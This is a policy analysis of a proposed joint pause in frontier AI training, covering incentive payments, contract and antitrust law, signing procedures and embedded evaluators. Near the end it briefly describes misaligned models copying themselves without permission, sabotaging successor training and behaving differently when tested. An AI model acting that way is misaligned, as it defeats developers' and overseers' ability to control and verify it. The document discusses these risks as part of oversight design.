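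A government could instead favour signatories when it buys AI services. This would cost little up front and could in principle be worth a great deal to a developer with many public-sector customers. Developers would find the promise hard to believe, though, because a company may need years to earn back the cost of signing through government contracts, and an administration can change its mind at any time. President Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic, mentioned in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, shows how quickly that can happen.

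Regulatory relief seems the worst choice. A government might promise signatories some protection from lawsuits if the pledge fails, which would cost the treasury nothing. People harmed by AI would bear the losses instead, just after developers had failed to agree to slow down. Amodei has rejected offering developers similar protection in exchange for complying with AI laws. He wrote in November that AI regulation "should not weaken" existing liability, as quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic might therefore be embarrassed to accept such a bonus.

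A government could use regulation more sensibly by penalizing refusal. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. A government that could impose such a rule might announce that, if the pledge failed, companies that had refused it would have to wait longer. In the formula, this would increase *D* instead of *F*. But a government able to do this could also consider requiring the pause directly.

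### Money for companies that fail to agree

Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay some of the world's richest companies when an agreement fails. The payment is defensible when the developers want the pledge, because the money would go only to the companies that signed, and $24 million is little to risk for a pause that might not happen otherwise. If voters still objected, a charity could fund the bonuses.

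I think the objection succeeds when bonuses are in the billions, because a government could pay $9 billion and get no delay. A success payment would at least buy the delay. But it would also mean paying companies to refrain from something that may be dangerous, and a developer hoping for one would have a reason to announce more ambitious training plans beforehand.

The sponsor might also refuse to pay. To prevent this, it could put the whole amount in escrow with a bank before the first developer signs. Damle and colleagues argue that a smart contract can do the same without a trusted third party, since everyone can inspect the rules and the balance. A smart contract can count donations, but it can't determine whether a company's signature covers its subsidiaries or whether a last-minute condition makes it invalid. Someone would still have to settle disputes, and with $36 billion at stake,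 the sponsor would have strong reasons to start one.

Bonuses could also attract companies that would never have trained a frontier model. Suppose the threshold requires all five developers, but any AI company may sign in support and collect the bonus. If four developers and a hundred start-ups signed, the sponsor would owe $624 million at $6 million each. Capping the total at $30 million would protect the sponsor, but each signatory's equal share would be less than $300,000, far too little to cover a developer's legal costs. The organiser should therefore decide who is eligible before anyone announces a bonus, and let other companies sign without receiving one.

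Even a company on a list of genuine frontier developers may have no training run planned during the pledge. Anthropic could have signed a pledge in November not to begin pretraining before January and given up nothing, since it had already decided to wait. This doesn't matter much if the bonus is meant to cover only signing costs, but a sponsor that pays for the delay itself would need evidence of the original plan, such as chip orders or board papers from before it announced the offer.

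## Making the pledge enforceable under contract and antitrust law

A bonus may persuade five companies to sign a pledge, but signing contractually obliges them to stop training only if the terms are definite, the parties intend to be bound, and each receives something in return. A threshold pledge can meet all three requirements. Each developer promises to pause in exchange for the others' promises, and the threshold is a *condition precedent*, an event that must happen before anyone has to pause. The greater difficulty is that US antitrust law may forbid competitors from making such a contract.

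### Who could enforce a pledge

| Form of the pledge | Who can sue | Remedy | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A consumer regulator, or customers who lost money by relying on it | An order to stop misleading people; compensation for proven losses | Usually years |
| Contract among developers | Any signatory | An order to stop training; agreed damages | Weeks for an emergency order, months or years for a final one |
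| Separate contracts with one auditor | The auditor, and other developers only if the contracts allow it | The same, but the auditor has little loss to claim for | The same |
| Statute with a stated condition | The agency named in the law | Fines and court orders | Potentially days once in force, after an unknown wait for Congress |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, may be able to act against a company that breaks a published pledge, even if the company never signed anything. The FTC can pursue companies that mislead consumers, and it has often treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. Facebook accepted an FTC order over such promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, and a penalty that comes seven years later is too late to enforce a six-month pause. It would also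 have to show that the pledge mattered to consumers, which is harder for the start date of a training run than for privacy. It might still investigate a broken pledge, since it is already investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Customers can sue under state law. *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in California let subscribers pursue part of a claim that Anthropic misleadingly marketed how much usage its top plans included. Those subscribers say they got less than they paid for. But if Anthropic broke a promise to pause, its subscribers would get a better model sooner, so they would struggle to show a loss.

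A large frontier developer could give a public pledge more force by writing it into the safety framework that California's Senate Bill 53 requires it to publish and comply with. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. However, that is far less than the billions that a delay might cost, and a company can change its framework by publishing the new version with its reasons.

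A contract among the developers lets those with the most at stake sue. Courts can move quickly. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, a Delaware court scheduled the trial for about three months later. Even on that unusually fast schedule, a six-month pause would be half over before the trial began. Arbitration can be faster. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator normally issues an order within 15 days of receiving the file. But *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal for joint pauses, points out that many legal systems make it hard to force a party to perform a contract, so a developer could pay the agreed fine and carry on training.

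If each developer instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the auditor can sue, but it may hesitate to take a paying client to court. The other developers can sue only if the contracts name them as intended beneficiaries.

American farm law shows how a statute could include a participation threshold. Under a 1937 act, the Secretary of Agriculture can issue orders that limit how much of certain crops reaches the market. Such an order generally needs the approval of two-thirds of the growers, by number or volume, and then binds every firm that handles the crop in the area. Congress could similarly require five named developers to pause once four of them accept the pause. This would prevent the fifth from free-riding, which a private pledge with the same threshold would allow.

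The Supreme Court upheld orders under the farm act in 1939, but three years earlier it had struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. Congress would therefore be safer writing the terms of the pause itself and letting the developers decide only whether it starts. No such law seems close to being enacted. Tam notes in *United States* that several bipartisan bills include ways to suspend or shut down dangerous AI systems, but none has passed.

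### Agreed damages and penalties

Proving the losses from a rival's breach would be slow and uncertain, so the developers would probably agree in advance on the sum owed for a breach. American courts enforce such *liquidated damages* if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a *penalty*, meaning a sum so far above any likely loss that it serves mainly to punish. English courts have been more willing to enforce these sums since 2015, rejecting them only if they are out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in seeing the contract performed.

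Agreed damages can deter a breach and still be a fair estimate of the loss it causes. In the earlier example where safety improves gradually, suppose all five developers sign and one secretly resumes training. It saves 4 and loses 2 of the shared benefit, so it gains 2. The other four lose 2 each, or 8 in total. Damages between 2 and 8 would deter a breach that was certain to be discovered, and a court could accept them as an estimate of the rivals' loss. If the chance of discovery is 25%, even damages of 8 have an expected value of only 2, which just equals the gain. If the chance is lower, damages high enough to deter the breach would be too high to defend as an estimate of that loss.

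The developers can't count harm to the public in the damages, because the public isn't a party to the contract. The auditor has an even weaker claim to large damages. It may lose only a fee if a developer breaks the pause, so a clause awarding it billions would look like a penalty to an American court. The contracts could send the money to the other developers instead, but that would link the competitors again, which the separate contracts were meant to avoid.

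### What directors owe shareholders

Shareholders might sue a company's directors for giving up six months of growth. They would generally sue on the company's behalf and claim damages from the directors personally. Such a suit takes years and wouldn't in itself release the company from the pledge. Delaware's courts, which hear many of these cases, rarely second-guess directors who inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and act in good faith for a plausible business reason.

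Directors have such a reason if a successful pledge is worth 10 to the company and costs it 4. If the pledge is worth only 3, signing sacrifices the company's interest to the public's, which is harder to defend in an ordinary corporation. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. That gives them more freedom to sign than the boards of Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have.

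Directors lose most of this protection if they knowingly have the company break the law, so a board would want to know whether the pledge complies with antitrust law before it considered anything else.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and they judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. But some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without considering the companies' reasons. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and agreements between competitors to limit output are usually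 illegal *per se* too.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) argues that a court could treat a joint pause as an output limit, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* makes the same point and adds that companies that agree to slow down together are in a much weaker legal position than companies that agree to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timeline.

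Developers could reply that they would keep selling their existing models during a pause, and that courts have reserved per se treatment for restraints they know well. No American court has ruled on an AI safety pause, but in 1969 the US government sued the main American carmakers for agreeing to limit competition in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. That case differs from a pause meant to reduce a danger, because pollution controls protected the public, but it shows that the government can treat slower innovation as the harm.

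Persuading a court to apply the rule of reason might not be enough, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The society's ethics code prohibited engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The Court rejected this defence, calling it a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act.

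The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so judges may weigh an agreement's effect on competition but not whether competition is a good thing. It therefore didn't need to decide whether the engineers were right about safety, and it refused to make an exception for dangerous goods and services. This undermines the developers' most natural defence, that racing is too dangerous. They would have to argue that the pause improved competition, perhaps by leading to products that customers could trust, but that seems a strained argument for a six-month halt to training.

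Felstead sees some merit in arguing that AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a bridge collapse can also harm people who never hired the engineer, so a court would have to rely mainly on the scale of the danger to treat AI differently.

Successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses, and each defendant is liable for the whole amount. Suppose a six-month pause made subscriptions worth 10% less. Thirty million subscribers paying $20 a month would lose $360 million, so the tripled damages would be $1.08 billion. If a developer thought it had a 10% chance of paying that, its expected cost would be $108 million, far more than the earlier guess of $5 million for signing. Subscribers lose money only if the pledge takes effect, so this liability adds to *L*, the loss that a refund bonus covers poorly.

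An agreement that violates antitrust law is also unenforceable as a contract. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court held that courts may not enforce a promise that the Sherman Act makes illegal. A developer that broke such an agreement by resuming training early could therefore benefit from its illegality by raising it as a defence, and any rival that sued would be giving the court evidence of its own part in the agreement.

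### Alaga and Schuett's four versions

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, if a test shows that a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on that model and similar ones. The other developers receive notice and pause similar work. After an investigation and new precautions, they resume once they have met a safety threshold. The five-company pledge could include this scheme. The contract would take effect once four companies signed, and a failed test would start each pause.

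In the voluntary version, developers publish test results without promising anything, and the public presses those with worrying results to stop. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this, because a company that decides alone hasn't made an agreement. But nobody can enforce this version, and a developer has no assurance that its rivals will stop too.

In the second version, developers sign a contract with one another. An outside body tests their models, the signatories monitor each other's compliance, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes over the contractual penalties. The contract creates a binding duty but carries the highest risk of per se treatment. The developers would also decide together when to resume, and Alaga and Schuett recognise that this may cause separate antitrust problems.

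They suggest a variation in which each developer makes its commitment to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a condition of membership. They imagine this would avoid the antitrust problem, but stress that they are not antitrust experts. The engineers' case is a reason to doubt that it would, because the engineers' ban on price competition was also an association's rule.

In the third version, a common auditor tests every developer's models and tells the developers when to stop and resume. Alaga and Schuett think this comes close to the best balance between what society needs and what developers might accept. Felstead considers it easier to defend than a direct contract, but points out that when one company's model fails a test, another company's output falls.

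The Toys "R" Us case suggests that using separate contracts wouldn't give much protection from antitrust liability, because a threshold clause assures each signatory in writing that competitors will be bound too. In the 1990s, several toy makers separately agreed with Toys "R" Us to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had also agreed with one another, partly because they had been unwilling to restrict sales without assurance that their competitors would do the same.

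In the fourth version, the law requires the tests and the pause, and a regulator oversees both. Companies that obey a binding law aren't conspiring, so the antitrust problem largely disappears.

Felstead's central argument is that a plaintiff could use each feature that makes a pause credible to show that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Developers need firm commitments, notice of failed tests, checks on compliance and a penalty for leaving before they can trust a pause. If they remove these features to reduce the legal risk, they are left with a voluntary pause.

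### The suit filed on 18 September

Six days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (called xAI earlier in this report) in federal court in northern California. The case is *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. The plaintiffs want to represent individual Americans who have bought subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini since 12 September. They argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly makes the subscriptions worth less.

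The plaintiffs argue that the companies made a contract in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the supportive replies that day from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as the acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the complaint as describing an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and it doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

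The plaintiffs also use the companies' comments about antitrust law against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Newsday's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the risk, and their decision to go ahead as proof of intent. A company that asks whether a pledge is lawful may therefore create evidence against itself, so it has good reason to ask the government before approaching rivals.

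According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs date the coordination to July, when the "Pacing the Frontier" letter acknowledged the pressure on companies not to slow down alone. They accept that AI development should slow for safety, but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability. They argue that antitrust laws "do not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

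The news site Arab48 reports that the plaintiffs are seeking triple damages and an injunction against joint limits on the pace of development, computing and training capacity, and release dates. An injunction in those terms would still let each company slow down independently, but it would prohibit the five-company pledge almost word for word.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of December 2026, there is no reported ruling on whether the four companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

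The subscribers' lawsuit faces real obstacles. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required complaints like theirs to contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because companies may act alike without having made one. Amodei's essay was so general that it is hard to say what the others accepted. The subscribers must also show that the alleged agreement slowed the improvement of models, even though OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced delays of their own. Lehane's confirmation probably helps the subscribers most, because it suggests that the companies did more than agree in public, though they may have discussed only safety tests.

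On 12 November, nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). If the nonprofits won, a court order would make the companies stop without an agreement among them.

### Would signatures be stronger evidence?

Conditional signatures would be far stronger evidence of an agreement than the September posts. A judge has to infer an agreement from the posts, whereas the example's contract states who must stop, what they must stop doing and for how long, and each signatory declares that it will act if the others do. The Supreme Court has described an antitrust agreement as a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and the contract would be a very clear example. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the restraint was unreasonable,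 but they would hardly need to argue that the agreement existed.

The threshold gives signatories some protection from antitrust claims until it is met. If only three developers sign and the pledge lapses, no one has slowed down, so customers have no losses to claim for. But section 1 of the Sherman Act covers an agreement even if the parties never carry it out, and a plaintiff could argue that the three had already agreed on a plan. The FTC has brought cases against companies for inviting a rival to collude, even when the rival refused. A developer that drafts the pledge and sends it to its competitors therefore takes a greater risk than an outside organiser.

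Payments between developers would increase the antitrust risk. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court allowed the FTC to challenge a drug company's payments to rivals that had agreed to delay their cheaper versions of its drug. A refund bonus is only loosely comparable, because it is paid only if the delay doesn't happen. A payment from one developer to another for a successful pause would be much closer. Money from a foundation or a government would avoid this resemblance, but the signatories would still have an agreement with one another.

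### The case against an exemption

Several current and former antitrust officials think companies can already cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He worries that established companies would use safety to keep out competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws can deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought the existing framework could accommodate safety coordination and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

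Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues more mildly that existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

These views don't amount to permission for a joint slowdown. Kanter also said AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the two antitrust agencies said companies were unlikely to break the law by sharing technical information about cyberattacks. As Mondaq points out, that statement covers information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, and doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development, output, capabilities or release dates.

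People may oppose an antitrust exemption because they think the law already allows useful cooperation, or because they think it rightly prohibits a slowdown. A developer told that "no exemption is needed" should ask which kind of cooperation the speaker means. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors about the harder case, in which firms agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities.

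For the five companies, a pledge to share test results or warn one another about attacks looks fairly safe under antitrust law, provided they keep prices and product plans out of it, but a pledge not to train for six months does not. The small trial suggested earlier, in which developers would wait 14 days before using a new model in AI research, falls in between. The burden would be small, but competitors would still be agreeing to develop more slowly, so even the trial would need legal advice.

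### Guidance, letters, exemptions and statutes

The quickest remedy would be new guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into the subject. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. This might make them less likely to sue, but the guidelines wouldn't bind courts, state attorneys general or the *Buist* plaintiffs.

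A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. A reply normally takes months, but during the Covid pandemic the agencies promised to answer urgent health proposals within seven days. The organiser could make a favourable letter a second condition of the pledge, so that no developer would have to pause until the department had issued one. This would expose a legal problem before anyone's duties began, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

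Informal support from officials offers even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum*, a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court said that companies gain no immunity merely because government employees know of their plan or tacitly approve it. The September accord with President Trump therefore couldn't by itself protect a joint pause, even if the companies added one to the accord.

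Congress could change antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, prefers a narrower change to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. That act guarantees that courts judge joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit plaintiffs to their actual losses rather than triple that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests allowing restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, as long as they are transparent, temporary and open to review. A six-month pause triggered by a failed test would meet those conditions better than one triggered by signatures alone.

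Felstead's other model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. A similar law for AI could cover sharing test results and accident reports, but it wouldn't cover a promise to stop training unless Congress included that too.

Antitrust exemptions can come with conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour for labs that cooperate on security, if they commit to regularly releasing capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. This would partly address the complaint about moats, because smaller companies would have strong models to build on. But labs would also have to release capable models on a schedule, which is in tension with a pledge to slow down.

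The Defense Production Act might offer a way to protect the pledge from antitrust claims without new legislation. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is unclear whether a pause in AI training would qualify. The agreement would also need the president's sponsorship, and President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

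A statute requiring the pause would give the firmest protection. A farm-style law could bind even the last holdout, while a narrow exemption would leave developers free to refuse the pause. Companies can lobby together for either. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the *Buist* plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, and US law generally protects joint lobbying from antitrust claims. Four developers could therefore petition Congress for a six-month pause at much less risk than if they promised one another to pause.

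### European competition law

An American exemption wouldn't protect a pledge that affects customers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit or control "technical development", and it makes prohibited agreements void. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on technology for cleaning diesel emissions. All three carmakers had the technology to clean emissions better than the law required.

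However, Article 101 allows an agreement if its benefits outweigh the harm to competition. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only necessary restrictions and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement by washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit to society as well as the savings on electricity bills.

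In that case, competitors agreed to stop making a product for the public's good, which makes it a better precedent for developers than any of the American cases. But they withdrew their worst machines and kept competing to improve the rest, while a training pause would hold back the best models. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, although they can ask the Commission for informal guidance on new questions. If they get it wrong, the maximum fine is 10% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $6.8 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

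## Collecting signatures, declaring the trigger and checking compliance

Suppose the antitrust problem has been resolved and an outside organiser wants to run the five-company pledge. It publishes the final terms: the five names, the threshold of four, the six-month duty and the closing date. Nobody can change them afterwards, since a late amendment would leave companies signing different versions. Signing opens on a Monday and closes at noon that Thursday. A *holder*, perhaps a bank or a law firm, receives each signature and checks that the person signing had the authority to bind the company and its affiliates. On Thursday afternoon the holder counts the signatures and declares the result. If at least four are valid, the duties start after a short period for objections, and an auditor begins checking that the signatories have stopped training. Otherwise the holder pays out any refund bonuses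 and the companies can continue training.

### Signing in public or under seal

The companies could sign in public, with each name published as it arrives. An early signature from OpenAI might persuade Google that the pledge was serious, and reporters would ask the other companies why they hadn't signed. But the first company to sign would be the only signatory for a while, possibly permanently, and investors may sell its shares in the meantime.

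Public signing also lets latecomers see whether their signatures are needed to trigger the pledge, so every developer would like to decide last. Kohnz found this effect when parties decide one after another.

*Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) analyses an alternative in which a holder keeps signatures secret until there are enough of them. The paper mainly concerns employees who want to criticise their employer but fear retaliation. In its example, one person has already signed a public letter, and four others agree with it but will sign only if it has enough names. Counting her own name, one needs at least two, another three, and the last two five each. If they sign publicly, the letter stops at three names, because either of the last two would be only the fourth. If a holder collects those two signatures privately and publishes them together, the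 letter goes from three names to five, and nobody appears in a group too small to protect her.

Asking the last two to sign publicly at noon wouldn't guarantee this, since one might sign and the other might not. Cashman proves that, in his model, any method that gives this guarantee and names nobody without permission must first hold some signatures in private.

Each signatory can set its own condition. The holder starts with everyone who has signed, removes anyone whose condition the group doesn't meet, and repeats this until nobody else drops out. Suppose four developers sign, and three require at least four signatories while the other requires five. The holder removes the one that requires five, which leaves only three, so the others must be removed too. A single published threshold is safer because it prevents one signatory from blocking the pledge with a stricter condition while appearing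 to support it.

Secrecy reduces what a developer loses by signing a pledge that fails. Suppose that, of the 0.5 in the example, 0.1 is legal fees and 0.4 is the harm from investors and customers learning that the company was ready to stop. If nobody finds out who signed a failed pledge, a signatory loses only the 0.1. With a threshold of five, the confidence it needs in each rival then falls from 54% to about 37%. A refund bonus of 0.4 has the same effect, but secrecy costs the sponsor nothing.

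Companies would find the secret hard to keep, though. For Cashman, a leak is any way that opponents can learn or infer who has signed. Cryptography can make the list unreadable to any single person, including the holder, but can't stop a director from talking to a reporter. In a group of five, the result also reveals a lot. If a sponsor pays out $24 million at $6 million a signature, it knows that four companies signed. Dividing a fixed budget equally among the signatories would hide the number from the sponsor, but each signatory could work it out from its own share.

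Sealed signing also protects companies that refuse, because if the pledge fails, a holdout can keep quiet and let its rivals take the blame. With public signing, everyone can see who held out. An organiser may therefore do better with public signing if it thinks four developers are willing and the fifth is bluffing, and with sealed signing if several are nervous.

The researchers' walkout proposed in May is closer to Cashman's setting, because an employer can retaliate against individuals. The holder could set a quota for each leading company as well as a total, for example 500 researchers with at least 50 from each of those companies. The holder would still have to confirm where people worked, and checking through a company login could reveal the signatories to their employer.

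### What listed companies must tell shareholders

Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta have public shareholders, which makes secrecy harder still. A listed American company must generally report a material contract outside its ordinary business within four business days of entering into it, even if the contract is conditional. A company that signed a binding pledge worth billions might therefore have to disclose it while the holder was still waiting for the other signatures.

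One way to avoid this is to treat each signature as an offer that the company can withdraw until the deadline, so that no contract exists until the holder declares the result. The Monday-to-Thursday schedule would also help, because the result would be public before any report was due. Securities lawyers would have to confirm that these arrangements work.

A company that is allowed to stay silent about signing still can't lie about it. *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, involved a company that denied being in merger talks while it was holding them. The Court held that the importance of such talks to investors depends on both the probability and the size of the merger. By that test, a sealed pledge with an even chance of costing Anthropic $28 billion could easily matter to investors. If a reporter asked Anthropic whether it had signed, the company should decline to comment. Executives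 who knew whether it had signed would have to stop trading its shares until the holder declared the result.

In Cashman's sample contract, the holder destroys the signatures if too few people sign. The defendants in *Buist* probably couldn't agree to this, because parties to a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. Their opponents could ask the court to make the holder hand over the signatures, so a company should assume that its decision to sign or refuse may be disclosed later.

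### Which duties an outsider can check

Once an open letter is published, its signers have done what they agreed to do. Cashman contrasts this with a promise to attend a later strike, which people must still keep. A pledge to pause is also a promise to act later, and unless the signatories can check on one another, they will again fear acting alone.

The table ranks five possible duties from easiest to hardest to check.

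| Duty | How an outsider could check | What a developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a test result | Read it | Unfavourable runs of the test; a better model it didn't test |
| Delay a release | Try to buy or download the model | Access for a few customers; a new model under an old name |
| Admit an evaluator | Ask the evaluator | Systems, records and staff outside the agreed access |
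| Delay a training run | Inspect computing records and sites | Work on undeclared chips; a run split up or relabelled |
| Limit internal use of a new model | Inspect usage logs and interview staff | Use that the logs don't record |

The duties that are easiest to check do little to slow companies down. A company can publish a test result and start a larger training run the next day. Delaying a release is a greater burden, but the company can still use the model internally.

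Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could start running copies of itself without permission, or sabotage the training of its successor, long before the company released it. Tests of the finished model would come too late. They can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, and they don't show whether the company's own monitors cover every use. Apollo, a nonprofit turned company that tests models for deception, argues that outsiders could not have caught the causes of July's Hugging Face incident by testing a finished model.

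California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his claim that the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The claim is unproven, but if even part of it is right, the public had been seeing very little of what happened inside OpenAI.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that one such team, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access at the company.

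METR's team at Anthropic has six people, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report. They have company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic's other partners have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish its review of one chapter of a risk report. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that publicity may have influenced METR's terms.

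OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' inner workings.

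These projects are useful, but they give assessors less access than Altman promised in September. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

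One of Apollo's terms would be a serious problem in a joint pledge. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told an evaluator about a secret training run, the evaluator could say that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but it couldn't report the run until it found other evidence.

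METR's project at OpenAI covers one run, so METR could tell the other signatories about that run but not whether there was a second one. Its access at Anthropic is better suited to checking a pause, although a risk assessor doesn't necessarily see every computing job. A pledge would need to give the evaluator the same terms at every developer, including the right to see every large computing job. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial precedent, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for it. One evaluator can evidently work with four rivals at once, though a common auditor brings the antitrust risk discussed earlier.

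An auditor with access may still lack independence. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter calling for evaluators to have editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and funding that continues even if their findings are unwelcome. Goodfire would be an awkward choice of auditor because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

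Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's more detailed standard still leaves loopholes. An evaluator may soften a report because it wants to be invited to the next evaluation, or because one of its staff hopes for a job at the company. A pledge could reduce the first temptation by appointing the auditor for the full six months and paying it in advance from the sponsor's money, though the auditor would still want to be hired for the next pledge. The pledge could also bar the auditor's staff from joining a signatory for a year or two.

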